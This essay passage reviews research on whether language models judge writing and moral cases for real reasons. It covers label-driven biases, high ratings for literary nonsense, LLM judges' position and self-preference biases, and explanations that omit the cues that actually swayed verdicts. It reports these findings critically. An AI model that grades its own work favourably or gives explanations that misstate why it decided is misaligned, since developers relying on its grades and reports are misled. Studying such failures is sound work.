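One exercise, a lipogram that leaves out the letter *e*, has a rule that anyone can check. Wright's version follows it, but GPT-4's uses the letter nine times. Models chose GPT-4's faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labelled as written by an AI and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as written by a person. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the *e*, so its stated reason was false. People, by contrast, chose it less often when they thought a person had written it (6 of 33) than when they thought an AI had (12 of 31).

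People were not always steadier than the models. For an exercise called "Feminine", the labels shifted people's judgements by 20.8 points and the models' by 7.7. Haverals and Martin did not ask people for their reasons, so it is not known whether those would have reversed too.

The readers in this experiment had to say which passage was better Cockney, and it is hard to see how the author's nature could be relevant to that. A critic can properly care who made a work when judging other qualities. If the question is whether an elegy for a dog is sincere, for example, it surely matters whether the poet had one.

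Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, measured ratings of single texts rather than choices between two, as in the previous experiment. ChatGPT wrote three stories in Italian in the manner of Roald Dahl, and four models then filled in a questionnaire about each. The instructions said the story was by a human author, an AI, or both together. Each model answered 100 times for every combination of story and attribution, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires.

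On a seven-point scale for beauty, the stories averaged 5.34 with a human author and 4.92 with an AI author. For excitement, the averages were 3.21 and 2.55. The models also rated whether a story could win a literary prize, with averages of 3.09 and 2.35 on a five-point scale. Stories by a human and an AI together mostly scored in between.

The prize result does not necessarily show prejudice, because many juries would probably be reluctant to honour a machine and a sensible forecaster would take that into account. This reason does not apply to the ratings for beauty. The attribution made little difference to plainer questions. The models identified violence in the stories 33.0% of the time when the stories were attributed to a human and 30.7% when they were attributed to an AI. The stated author therefore affected the models' judgements of quality much more than their judgements of content.

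The effect on beauty is less than half a point, and the 3,600 questionnaires behind it are repeated answers from only four models about three stories. The models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and a small version of LLaMA 3.1) were well behind the leading ones by 2026. Rospocher and colleagues add that the differences in ChatGPT's answers were often too small to be statistically significant.

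People also rate a story partly by who they think wrote it. The Politis newspaper column *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής* describes an American study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in which 1,682 people each read one short story labelled as written by a person or by AI. Half of the labels were false. The readers preferred the stories that GPT-4 had written, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written.

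Hume thought a true judge should consider only the object being judged. This evidence suggests that language models show a common human prejudice about authors, presumably learned from human writing, and that some show it more strongly than people do.

### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models with text that looked literary but made no sense, according to a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. He began with three short, plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and had the models rate each for literary quality out of ten. One of the most extreme begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus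 haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and says they consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. At the time of the report, the work had not been peer reviewed. The report gives no average scores, so it is hard to say how large the effect was.

The most likely explanation is similar to the case of the gilt frames. In published writing, strange metaphors and learned words often go with literary ambition, and sometimes with literary merit, so a model could do quite well by responding to the wording alone. When Heilig separated the wording from the merit, the ratings followed the wording.

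This result may be compatible with Moëll's finding that simpler vocabulary hardly lowered a passage's rating. The two studies tested different models and changed their texts in opposite directions. A page of Woolf in plainer words keeps its structure and much of its voice, whereas Heilig's three sentences have little merit without the grand words. Unusual words may therefore raise a low rating even though removing them does little to lower a high one. An experimenter could test this by adding the same words to good and bad passages.

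Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT's responses described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. The phrases might instead have been in the model's training data. Either way, a low mark for those phrases would no longer show that the model could detect nonsense, and anyone who repeats the test needs new sentences.

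Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, agreed that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgement, but told AFP that he was not sure people are very different. His doubt is reasonable, since plenty of readers have admired a poem they could not make sense of, and The Star reports no ratings from people for comparison. Shevlin also pointed to a practical danger where nobody checks the results, for example at academic journals that use language models to review submissions. Heilig had found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower a model's evaluation of it.

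### How well people know their own reasons

Experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness provide good evidence for Shevlin's doubt. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only a minority of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

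Hall, Johansson and colleagues later did the same with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers caught no more than half of the swaps, even between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People can be wrong about the basis of a literary judgement too. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had non-expert readers judge poems by well-known poets and AI imitations. According to The Decoder, the AI's poems matched or beat the human ones on 13 ratings, including beauty and wit, and did especially well on rhythm and sound. Porter and Machery suggest that the readers found the AI's more direct language easier to understand. They also found that readers took their own liking for a poem as evidence that a person had written it, so a reader might believe she had recognised human writing when she had only enjoyed the poem.

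A person who cites earrings that played no part in her choice can still have reasons. So praising and then faulting the same Cockney spelling cannot by itself show that a model is incapable of having them.

But choice blindness differs from what the label experiments found. In choice blindness, the experimenter swaps the photographs after the person has chosen, so her explanation is wrong, but her original preference may have had a good basis that she failed to report. In the label experiments, the verdict itself changed. The models' 34.3 points should be compared with the 13.7 points for people in the same experiment. On the lipogram, where there was a plain fact to get right, people held to the rule and the models did not.

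The comparison with Porter and Machery's readers also sets a rather low standard for the models. Someone who wants an opinion on an elegy hopes for a practised reader, but these readers were not practised. If they preferred the poems that were easiest to follow, a model whose ratings agree with theirs may have learned only which poems are easy to follow.

People's errors also vary more than models' errors do. If an editor doubts one reader's opinion of a poem, she can ask another, who will probably have different weaknesses. All 13 models in Haverals and Martin's experiment were biased in the same direction, so asking a second model would have been less of a safeguard.

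A fairer comparison would give the 40 poems, with the same cuts, to experienced readers who had also quoted a line to support each mark. They might lower their marks for 9 poems when the praised line was cut and for 8 when the other line was cut. The model's stated reasons would then be no worse than theirs, but neither set of reasons would help a poet decide which line to keep.

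## Models as judges of people and of other models' answers

A poet who asks a model about her elegy can ignore the reply. But developers also use language models to judge thousands of other models' answers, and often let the verdicts decide what those models learn. Such a judge has the advantage of seeing the full text of each answer, just as it sees all sixteen lines of the elegy. However, it is given the standard only by description, in written instructions about what a good answer is like.

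### How a model grades an answer

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to write better criticism. She has it comment on the elegy for the dog, then gives the judge the poem, the comment and a rubric (a list of criteria, weighted in this case). The judge marks whether the comment meets each criterion and may add a sentence of explanation.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the command to weep in the last stanza | +3 | Yes |
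| Explains why the earlier stanzas do not prepare for it | +2 | No |
| Quotes the words it discusses | +1 | Yes |
| Describes something that is not in the poem | −2 | Yes |

A simple way to score the comment is to add up the weights of the criteria it got right and divide by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs. The comment got the first and third right. It got the last one wrong because it mentioned a collar that the poet never mentions. Its score is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2 + 1 + 2), or 50%.

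To train the chatbot, the developer has it write several comments on the same poem and has the judge grade them. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot's network so that comments like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Over many rounds, the chatbot's comments take on the qualities the judge rewards, including ones the developer never put in the rubric. If the judge scores long comments too highly, the chatbot will probably learn to write long comments.

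*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares rubrics with two older methods. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, and in direct assessment, it gives one answer an overall score. Developers increasingly use rubrics to test models and to supply rewards in training.

How much a rubric leaves to the judge depends on its wording. Almost any reader can tell whether a comment quotes the poem, but if a criterion asks for a *sensitive* comment, the judge must already be able to recognise sensitivity in criticism, because the word alone does not explain how.

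### Order, length and the judge's own answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026. They showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignores position should choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19.2, so it favoured one position roughly 69% of the time.

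A judge can be right on average and still change many individual verdicts when the order of the answers changes. Norman and colleagues measured this for 16 judges. The median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on pairs labelled with people's preferences and 17% on a harder set in which one answer was objectively correct. GPT-4o mini's figure rose from 13% to 38%. Many judges seem to rely more on order when they find it harder to tell which answer is better, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder set. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and the results could be different with it on.

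Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal this problem. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest bias, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself when given the same pairs again, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Agreement with people is a poor check too. Norman and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is how often the judge and the human label agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 matched people's preferences about equally well (kappas of 0.47 and 0.46). On the set with objectively correct answers, Llama scored 0.28 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. A judge can evidently learn what people like in an answer without being very good at telling whether the answer is right.

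The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length, at most about 0.01 for any of the 21 judges, though they warn that they used a single prompt template. The result is a little surprising, because longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that chose only on quality should still tend to prefer them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content more directly. Most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, so that the extra length was real content, all five chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which covers judges that also take images, making an answer wordier without changing its meaning affected verdicts more than changing the order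 did. Length has probably become less of a problem for some judges and prompts, but it still affects verdicts.

A judge may also favour its own work. To measure this fairly, one needs cases where the judge is plainly wrong, since a good model's answers may deserve their high marks. Pombal and colleagues used programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes each test. For each judge they calculated

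R is the share of failures in a model's own answers that the model wrongly passed, divided by the average of the same share for unrelated models' answers.

A judge with no bias towards itself has an R of 1. Qwen 3 235B scored 0.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.8, GPT-oss-120B 6.0 and GPT-5 about 20. GPT-5's ratio makes its bias sound worse than it is, because 97% of its verdicts were right and a ratio of two small error rates can easily be large. The bias still seems to be real, and not just a result of GPT-5's own mistakes being subtler than other models' mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard twelve judges found them to grade, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

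These criteria were entirely objective, so precise wording does not remove the bias. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Criteria about communication were more prone to the bias than criteria about accuracy.

Rubrics remove the effect of order, because the judge sees only one answer at a time. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on simple instructions such as "no commas", judges favoured themselves much less with a rubric than when choosing between two answers. But the rubric was not clearly better than asking for one overall score. A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias further without eliminating it.

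### What the judge's explanation leaves out

A judge usually explains its verdict, so a developer might hope to detect these influences by reading the explanations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues began a line of research on whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. In recent experiments on judges, researchers attach false labels to texts, much as Haverals and Martin did with Queneau's exercises, and count how many explanations mention the label.

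*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a test in which language models judged two responses, one labelled as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950. The experimenters then swapped the labels without changing the texts. On LitBench, a collection of creative writing, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards whichever text had the newer date, and Gemini's by 4%. The judges also favoured texts labelled as human over texts labelled as a language model's, and both over texts of unknown origin. Their explanations never cited the labels.

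*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also measures how often a cue shifts the verdict and how often the explanation acknowledges the cue. All the judges responded to irrelevant cues, most strongly to those about dates and education. Their explanations rarely acknowledged a cue, even when it changed their verdicts sharply.

So the explanations are incomplete, but they may still have some value. A shift of 16% could leave most of GPT-4o's verdicts unchanged, and in those cases the merits it cited may well have been the basis. But nobody can tell from an explanation whether the merits it cites were the basis for the verdict.

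A label might also change how the judge reads the text. Someone who thinks a story dates from 1950 may find its dialogue stiff and mark it down for that. The stiff dialogue would then be part of the basis for her judgement, although she would not have found it stiff under a different date. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes checking whether the explanations, as well as the rankings, stay the same when such cues change. The models that praised and then faulted the same Cockney spelling would fail this check. The paper also proposes a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. If the name is accurate, the remedy should work best when the judge collects its evidence before it is given the label.

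Grading the explanations by rubric would probably not help, because a judge that honestly wrote "I preferred this story because it was dated 2025" would score poorly on most rubrics.

### People and what they did

A model that reads the laboratory's reference letter could go wrong in the same way. Of the cues in these experiments, the education cues are the most similar to the famous university's letterhead, though they came with texts for the judge to compare rather than job applications.

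A letterhead is also somewhat more relevant than a false date on a story. A committee may know from experience that supervisors at one university write candid letters while those at another praise everyone, and it could then reasonably trust a letter from the first university more. If the model's recommendation changed with the letterhead, that would not by itself show bad judgement. The change would be harder to defend if the only reason the model gave was the candidate's generosity.

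A clearer example involves conduct. Shaw and colleagues (2026) gave models moral cases with and without irrelevant emotional context. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this context could shift the models' judgements by more than 30%, even where the right judgement was fairly clear.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a more encouraging result from his own group. The group had models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then asked for the lists again after adding irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript, or distractions borrowed from an earlier paper. The capable models' lists hardly changed, but a very small model failed completely.

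The two results are compatible, and together they are more troubling than either is alone. A model might list the evenings, the two juniors and the name left off the paper both with and without the distraction, yet recommend the candidate in only one of the two cases. Its stated reasons could not then be the whole basis for its verdict. To find out whether this happens, an experimenter would have to record the lists and the verdicts of the same models on the same cases. In the laboratory example, she could add a sentence about the death of the supervisor's cat to the supervisor's letter, and see whether the recommendation changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

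### Scoring moral reasons as well as verdicts

Researchers who test models on moral questions look at reasons because reasonable people disagree on many of these questions, which leaves no agreed verdict to mark a model against. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, suggest holding a model to the standards people apply to one another. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should support them with adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They think a justification has value only if the person or model giving it would treat the same consideration as binding in the next similar case. Otherwise it doesn't help others predict what they will do.

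Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on models' moral competence. Researchers asked models for verdicts in all but one of the papers, asked for justifications in 33, and assessed how good the reasoning was in 27. None of them investigated whether the justifications "genuinely grounded" the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues finished searching for papers in July 2025, so the survey does not cover later work.

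They also complain that almost every test case comes with the morally relevant facts already picked out. The laboratory's letter does too. A model given only the laboratory's emails would have to notice the evenings and the missing name itself.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores the reasons models give. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. Some criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies a particular consideration or explains how competing considerations bear on one another, and others cover whether the advice is helpful or harmful. GPT-oss-120b then judged whether a model's written reasoning met each criterion.

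For 30 of the dilemmas, experts also wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance, so the rubrics seem to reward the reasoning whichever conclusion it supports.

On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations. (These figures come from the results for each model. The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%.) Models can apparently produce the right considerations more easily than they can explain why one outweighs another.

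Length is again a problem here, because a model that writes more is likely to meet more criteria. Chiu and colleagues also report a corrected score, which multiplies the original by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. They compared models by size within five families, and the largest model came first in none of them before the correction and in four after it. The correction is severe, since it halves the score of a model that writes twice as much, and it is hard to say which ranking is more accurate.

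Zhu and Lazar think the low scores were partly due to the rubrics. Many criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed, for instance by requiring a response to be both "suitable and humane" when it might be only one of these. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the rewrites. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score for the same answers from 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

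This shows how much depends on how the standard is described, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well. Models rewrote the standard that models then had to meet, and under the new wording Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The new criteria may be too loose to separate good moral reasoning from passable. Lazar also points out that nobody knows how people would have scored on the original test, so it is unclear whether 70% was a bad score.

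Neither *Beyond Verdicts* nor *MoReBench* shows that a model's reasons were the basis of its verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* is a survey that found nobody had examined this. *MoReBench*, like Hu and colleagues' audit of explanations, grades only what a model writes. Chiu and colleagues did grade the "thinking" that some models write before they answer, which may be closer to the basis than the answer is, but for models such as GPT-5 they had only summaries of it. Models' scores for their thinking also correlated only loosely with their scores for final answers (0.47 after the length correction and 0.21 before it), and either correlation could be due to chance. Zhu and Lazar say that their results leave the question open.

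Another experiment from Lazar's group tests this more directly, because it doesn't rely on explanations. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, with steadily more of whatever made the statement worth choosing. In the laboratory example, the versions might describe a candidate who gave up one evening to teach a colleague, then two, then five, and so on up to thirty. When the models compared the versions, they put them in the expected order about 97% of the time.

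The researchers then had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with the order reversed in half of the trials. If the models were treating the feature as a reason, a version with more of it should have beaten the same rival at least as often as a version with less. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, and one base model scored 10%. So a model may judge thirty evenings more generous than five, yet choose the five-evening candidate over some rival more often than it chooses the thirty-evening one.

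Lazar thinks this kind of coherence across forced choices would give people more confidence that a model's justifications match its motivations, since current models can easily justify either side of a question. He does not claim that the choices predict what models do in practice. His argument seems right but limited, because a model could give the candidate credit for every extra evening and still give her more credit for a famous university's letterhead.

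## Whether a language model can have reasons at all

A language model that gave the candidate more credit for every extra evening of unpaid help would be consistent about generosity. A crude filter that passes any letter describing unpaid help would also be consistent, but hardly anyone thinks the filter has reasons. Several recent papers examine what such a filter lacks and whether a language model lacks it too.

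### Being held to what one says

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom described conversation as a game in which speakers keep score on one another. A speaker who asserts something takes on a *commitment* to it and to whatever follows from it, including consequences she hasn't noticed. She also needs an *entitlement* to it, which she can lose if it conflicts with something else she has said. Brandom's view is called inferentialism because it explains meaning through inference. On this view, understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out, given the other things one accepts. For example, "it's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but "it's unripe" if it is a blackberry.

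Suppose a critic faults an elegy for telling readers to weep before giving them cause. She must then find the same fault in the next elegy that does this, or explain the difference. If she praises the next one for its open feeling, others can point out the inconsistency, and she must withdraw or revise one of the remarks.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends that article's claim that language models do not do this. Sambrotta starts from Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving as the rule requires. A woman who walks home by the same street every evening is not following a rule, and she makes no mistake if one evening she takes another. Sambrotta holds that training gives a model only regularities of this sort, about which words tend to follow which. People who correct a child treat her as answerable for what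 she said, whereas developers who adjust a network's weights only make some outputs more likely.

Sambrotta's commentary proposes that when a model calls the elegy sentimental, it produces a "degenerate speech act", which has the form of an assertion although nobody has taken on the commitment. Users go along with it rather as they would with a game of make-believe. Sambrotta rejects two other explanations. One is that the model speaks on someone's behalf, as a press officer does, but in ordinary use nobody stands behind the particular verdict. The other is that the model is like a small child who half grasps the rules of assertion, which Sambrotta rejects because models respond to a different kind of norm, a statistical one.

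The argument is weakest where it infers what a network now does from how it learned. This inference looks much like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against, and not all admirers of Brandom accept it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, examine how his account of meaning fits the workings of language models, and Sambrotta cites a 2026 paper by Simonelli, "Sapience without sentience: an inferentialist approach to LLMs". Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, draws on Brandom mainly to shift attention from reference to assertion and accountability. He thinks these matter more because a model may refer to the right thing and still say something false about it.

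Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to a conversation. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model recommended regulation instead of a ban, partly because such companions can give "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider the question in loaded terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It accepted that these concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, saying that they strengthened the case for regulation and that governments regulate social media without banning it. Finally, he asked it to suppose that long-term studies showed companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict its claim about comfort and make prohibition "more defensible", but it never said outright that the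 claim had been false.

Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing a revision than at making one. I doubt the exchange shows this, though he is open about how small it is. Someone asked to suppose that studies show harm need not retract what she believes, because a supposition isn't evidence. He answers that the trouble is the model's use of caution to avoid taking on the new commitment, not caution itself. But it is hard to see how else a cautious speaker would behave. A real conflict would make a better test. The poet could point out a line in the second stanza that does give cause for grief, and see whether the model withdraws "sentimental" and judges her next poem accordingly.

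He also considers the objection that most people would have hedged just as Claude did. He replies that a person lapses within a social practice in which others can later hold her to what she said, while Claude is bound to its earlier answers only by readers who choose to see them as coming from one continuous speaker.

This reply makes the defect depend partly on arrangements outside the model. A poetry magazine could make a model more answerable than most reviewers by keeping a permanent record of its verdicts, challenging each inconsistency, and requiring it to withdraw or explain. If an inferentialist says that the model still would not treat the record *as* binding, then something inside the model is missing after all, and the inferentialist needs to say what. Giving a reason also differs from having one. A reader who winces at the last stanza, closes the magazine and never mentions the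 poem to anyone has a reason for disliking it. Brandom can say that she belongs to a community of speakers who could have challenged her, but his theory still seems a better account of giving reasons than of having them.

### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) locates the defect inside the model. He argues that reasons do not guide language models' outputs, as a step towards his conclusion that the models cannot be morally responsible.

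The argument depends on intentionality, which is what philosophers call the property of being about something. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and if the yard is empty she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its display is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness *intrinsic* and the thermometer's *derived*. He argues that language models have only the derived kind, because they learn how words relate to other words and have no access to what the words stand for. He adds that an agent can be committed to an action only if she can take it as her own, and he finds nothing in these systems that does this.

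His title refers to the last step in producing text, when a program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities the network has computed. Suppose that after processing the elegy, a model gives a 70% probability to calling it weak and 30% to calling it moving. About seven in ten users who ask will be told the poem is weak. Keshet is right that this draw is not a choice. But the model computed the 70% from the poem, and the figure might drop to 20% if the poet added two stanzas. If anything in the system responds to sentimentality, it does so before the draw, in the computation that sets the probabilities. Developers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but that would not give the model any reasons it lacked before.

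Keshet's argument therefore depends on intrinsic intentionality. He extends it to models that write out intermediate steps and compare candidate answers, saying that they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score and do not recognise reasons "as reasons". A functionalist would object that a state is a belief or a preference because of its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it does in combination with other states. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful for it. But functionalists usually care about the organisation in between as well, so his reply addresses a cruder view than theirs. And since he allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, he needs to explain which physical arrangements have it. Contact with the world is the obvious candidate. His evidence that models given images still fall short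 is that they rely too heavily on text and describe things that aren't there, which sounds like a fault that developers could reduce.

Moral responsibility also requires more than having a reason. A three-year-old who pushes a picture book away because the wolf frightens her has a reason, but nobody would hold her responsible the way they would an adult.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a related case against any system that works by optimisation. It argues that responding to norms, including norms about when to stop inquiring and when to withhold an answer, requires a capacity to keep certain boundaries absolute and to suspend processing. We can test this with the landscape. A model given the catalogue entry without the word "graceful" ought to decline to say whether the painting is graceful, however hard the user presses. A model that always declined would be behaving as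 the norm requires, but someone who thinks conduct is never enough would still ask Wittgenstein's question of whether it was *following* the norm.

### Board positions and beliefs

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give the most developed answer to Keshet's kind of scepticism. They take the leading theories of what makes an inner state represent something and ask whether language models meet each theory's conditions.

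Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. They then trained a probe to read from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The probe might have computed this from the list of moves by itself, so they also edited the activity, in effect changing what stood on a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it had been using the information. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move its training had left out.

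Language models lack senses, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that text about cats is partly caused by cats, so a causal chain runs from the animal to the network. A capable system might also form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations.

They are more cautious about belief and desire, which they think also require dispositions to act. Cappelen and Dever, whom they cite, argue more directly that models have both because models answer questions and make suggestions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does, while representationalists require inner states that play the right causal roles. Software agents that break a large task into parts, write code, test it and change the plan when it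 fails seem to behave as if they wanted something. But the user sets their goals, and many of these agents begin each session with no memory of the last.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce quite different behaviour. Suppose a model calls the elegy sentimental when a stranger submits it and moving when the user says that her own dog has just died. They suggest two ways of defending the idea. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Then one agent found the poem sentimental and the other did not, and neither has anything to retract. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe.

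The second suggestion would have the odd consequence that the model might possess the reason, in that it represented the last stanza as unearned, but not base what it told the bereaved user on that reason. Like the man who rescues the child for a reward, the model would base even its candid verdict to the stranger on the poem only because candour pleases strangers.

Sentimentality in a poem is also harder to probe for than the state of a board. The rules of Othello fix what is on each square, so Li and colleagues could check their probe against the facts. Researchers would have to train a probe for sentimentality on poems that people had already labelled, and it might then find activity that corresponds to the sort of poem critics call sentimental rather than to sentimentality itself. Some researchers also think that Othello-GPT picks its moves by thousands of separate rules rather than a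 few principles, which would make it resemble Sibley's man without taste and his stock of generalisations. But Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such findings may involve representations that are present but extremely complex and sensitive to context, and on Sibley's account delicacy is sensitive to context too.

### Many reviews of one painting

Even a model that represents the world well has to overcome the errors and omissions in the human writing it learns from. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that it can, because truths connect in a "relatively simple web" that lies do not fit into. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) asks whether this holds for truths about value.

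Truths can be called systematic if they are consistent and also support one another. Nicholas Rescher's example is a grid of nine squares with a single cross in it. If the cross is not in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row, then it cannot be in the right-hand column, so someone who forgot that last fact could work it out from the others. Systematic truths also help expose falsehoods. A detective may at first believe several witnesses who have agreed on a story, but sooner or later the story contradicts something she has established, and she can then reconsider everything they told her.

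Queloz doubts that a model can rely on coherence in this way when it reasons about values. He draws on value pluralists, who hold that there are many distinct values, that these can conflict in ways nobody can resolve without loss, and that there is no common scale for weighing one against another. The truths about values therefore need not fit together. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, but when honesty and kindness require different things, both claims may be sound, and whoever acts on one can properly regret not meeting the other. A model then could not treat a conflict between values as a sign of error, or use coherence to fill gaps in its knowledge of them. This conclusion depends on pluralism, which a utilitarian, who measures everything by one value, would reject.

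A text-only model might have forty critics' reviews of the river landscape. If one critic puts the boat on the left and the other thirty-nine put it on the right, the model can correct him as the detective would. But if thirty call the far bank graceful and ten call it timid, nothing else in the reviews shows who is right. The ten may lack taste, or they may have noticed something the others missed.

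Queloz takes his examples mainly from ethics and politics, and the pluralists' reasons apply only partly to painting. Honesty and kindness conflict because a person sometimes cannot act on both, but a critic can call a painted bank both graceful and a little timid without contradiction. These qualities compete when somebody has to give a verdict and decide whether the grace makes up for the timidity. Pluralism therefore gives some reason to doubt that a model could work out the verdict by coherence. The doubt about whether it could work out the grace comes from Sibley, who denied that any set of plain features is sufficient for grace.

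Coherence is still somewhat useful. A critic who praises the bank's unbroken sweep becomes less credible if the other thirty-nine mention a jetty in the middle of it. The model might also have information about how these critics judged other paintings, and give more weight to those who noticed things that others later confirmed. This would work better than counting how many critics hold each view, though the model's conclusion would be about which critics to trust. Queloz allows that a more sophisticated model could learn to predict reliably which considerations people would find relevant. Such a model could presumably predict a forty-first review in the same way, since the reviews don't have to agree for it to make a prediction.

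I think the strongest objection is that people face the same lack of system and still judge new cases. They find the faults of a new elegy by reading it, not by deriving them from a coherent body of truths about elegies. A model with the whole poem can at least process the same lines, so the lack of such a body of truths matters much less there than it does for a painting the model knows only from reviews. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the failure Queloz describes to how current systems are built, because they reproduce and interpolate but struggle to recombine familiar parts in new ways. Every new poem is such a recombination, so the difficulty would extend to poems as well. However, agents that write and debug software across many files seem to do a fair amount of recombining.

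Queloz's second argument is that once all the considerations are in, a person who has to act must still decide which matters most to her, and no adviser can do that for her. Muriel Leuenberger responded that the personal character of such decisions is a reason not to build *personalised* moral advisers. Queloz argues in his reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, that the lack of system limits general-purpose advisers too. His argument applies to the hiring committee if one candidate is more generous and another more candid, and to a collector who can afford only one of two pictures, one graceful and one forceful. It does not apply to someone who only wants to know whether the bank is graceful.

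### A stand-in for appreciation

Even if a model represents the elegy's sentimentality and its verdict depends on it, Gorodeisky and Marcus would say that the model has made no aesthetic judgement, because it feels nothing. But perhaps some inner state could function in the model as dislike does in a reader.

Such a state would have to be active for sentimental poems that were new to the model, and weaken if the poet added two stanzas that justified the ending's emotion. If experimenters suppressed it, the model should stop criticizing the poem but still describe its rhymes correctly. The state should also affect more than the verdict, as distaste does in people. It might influence which of two poems the model chose to continue, or what the model changed when asked to revise.

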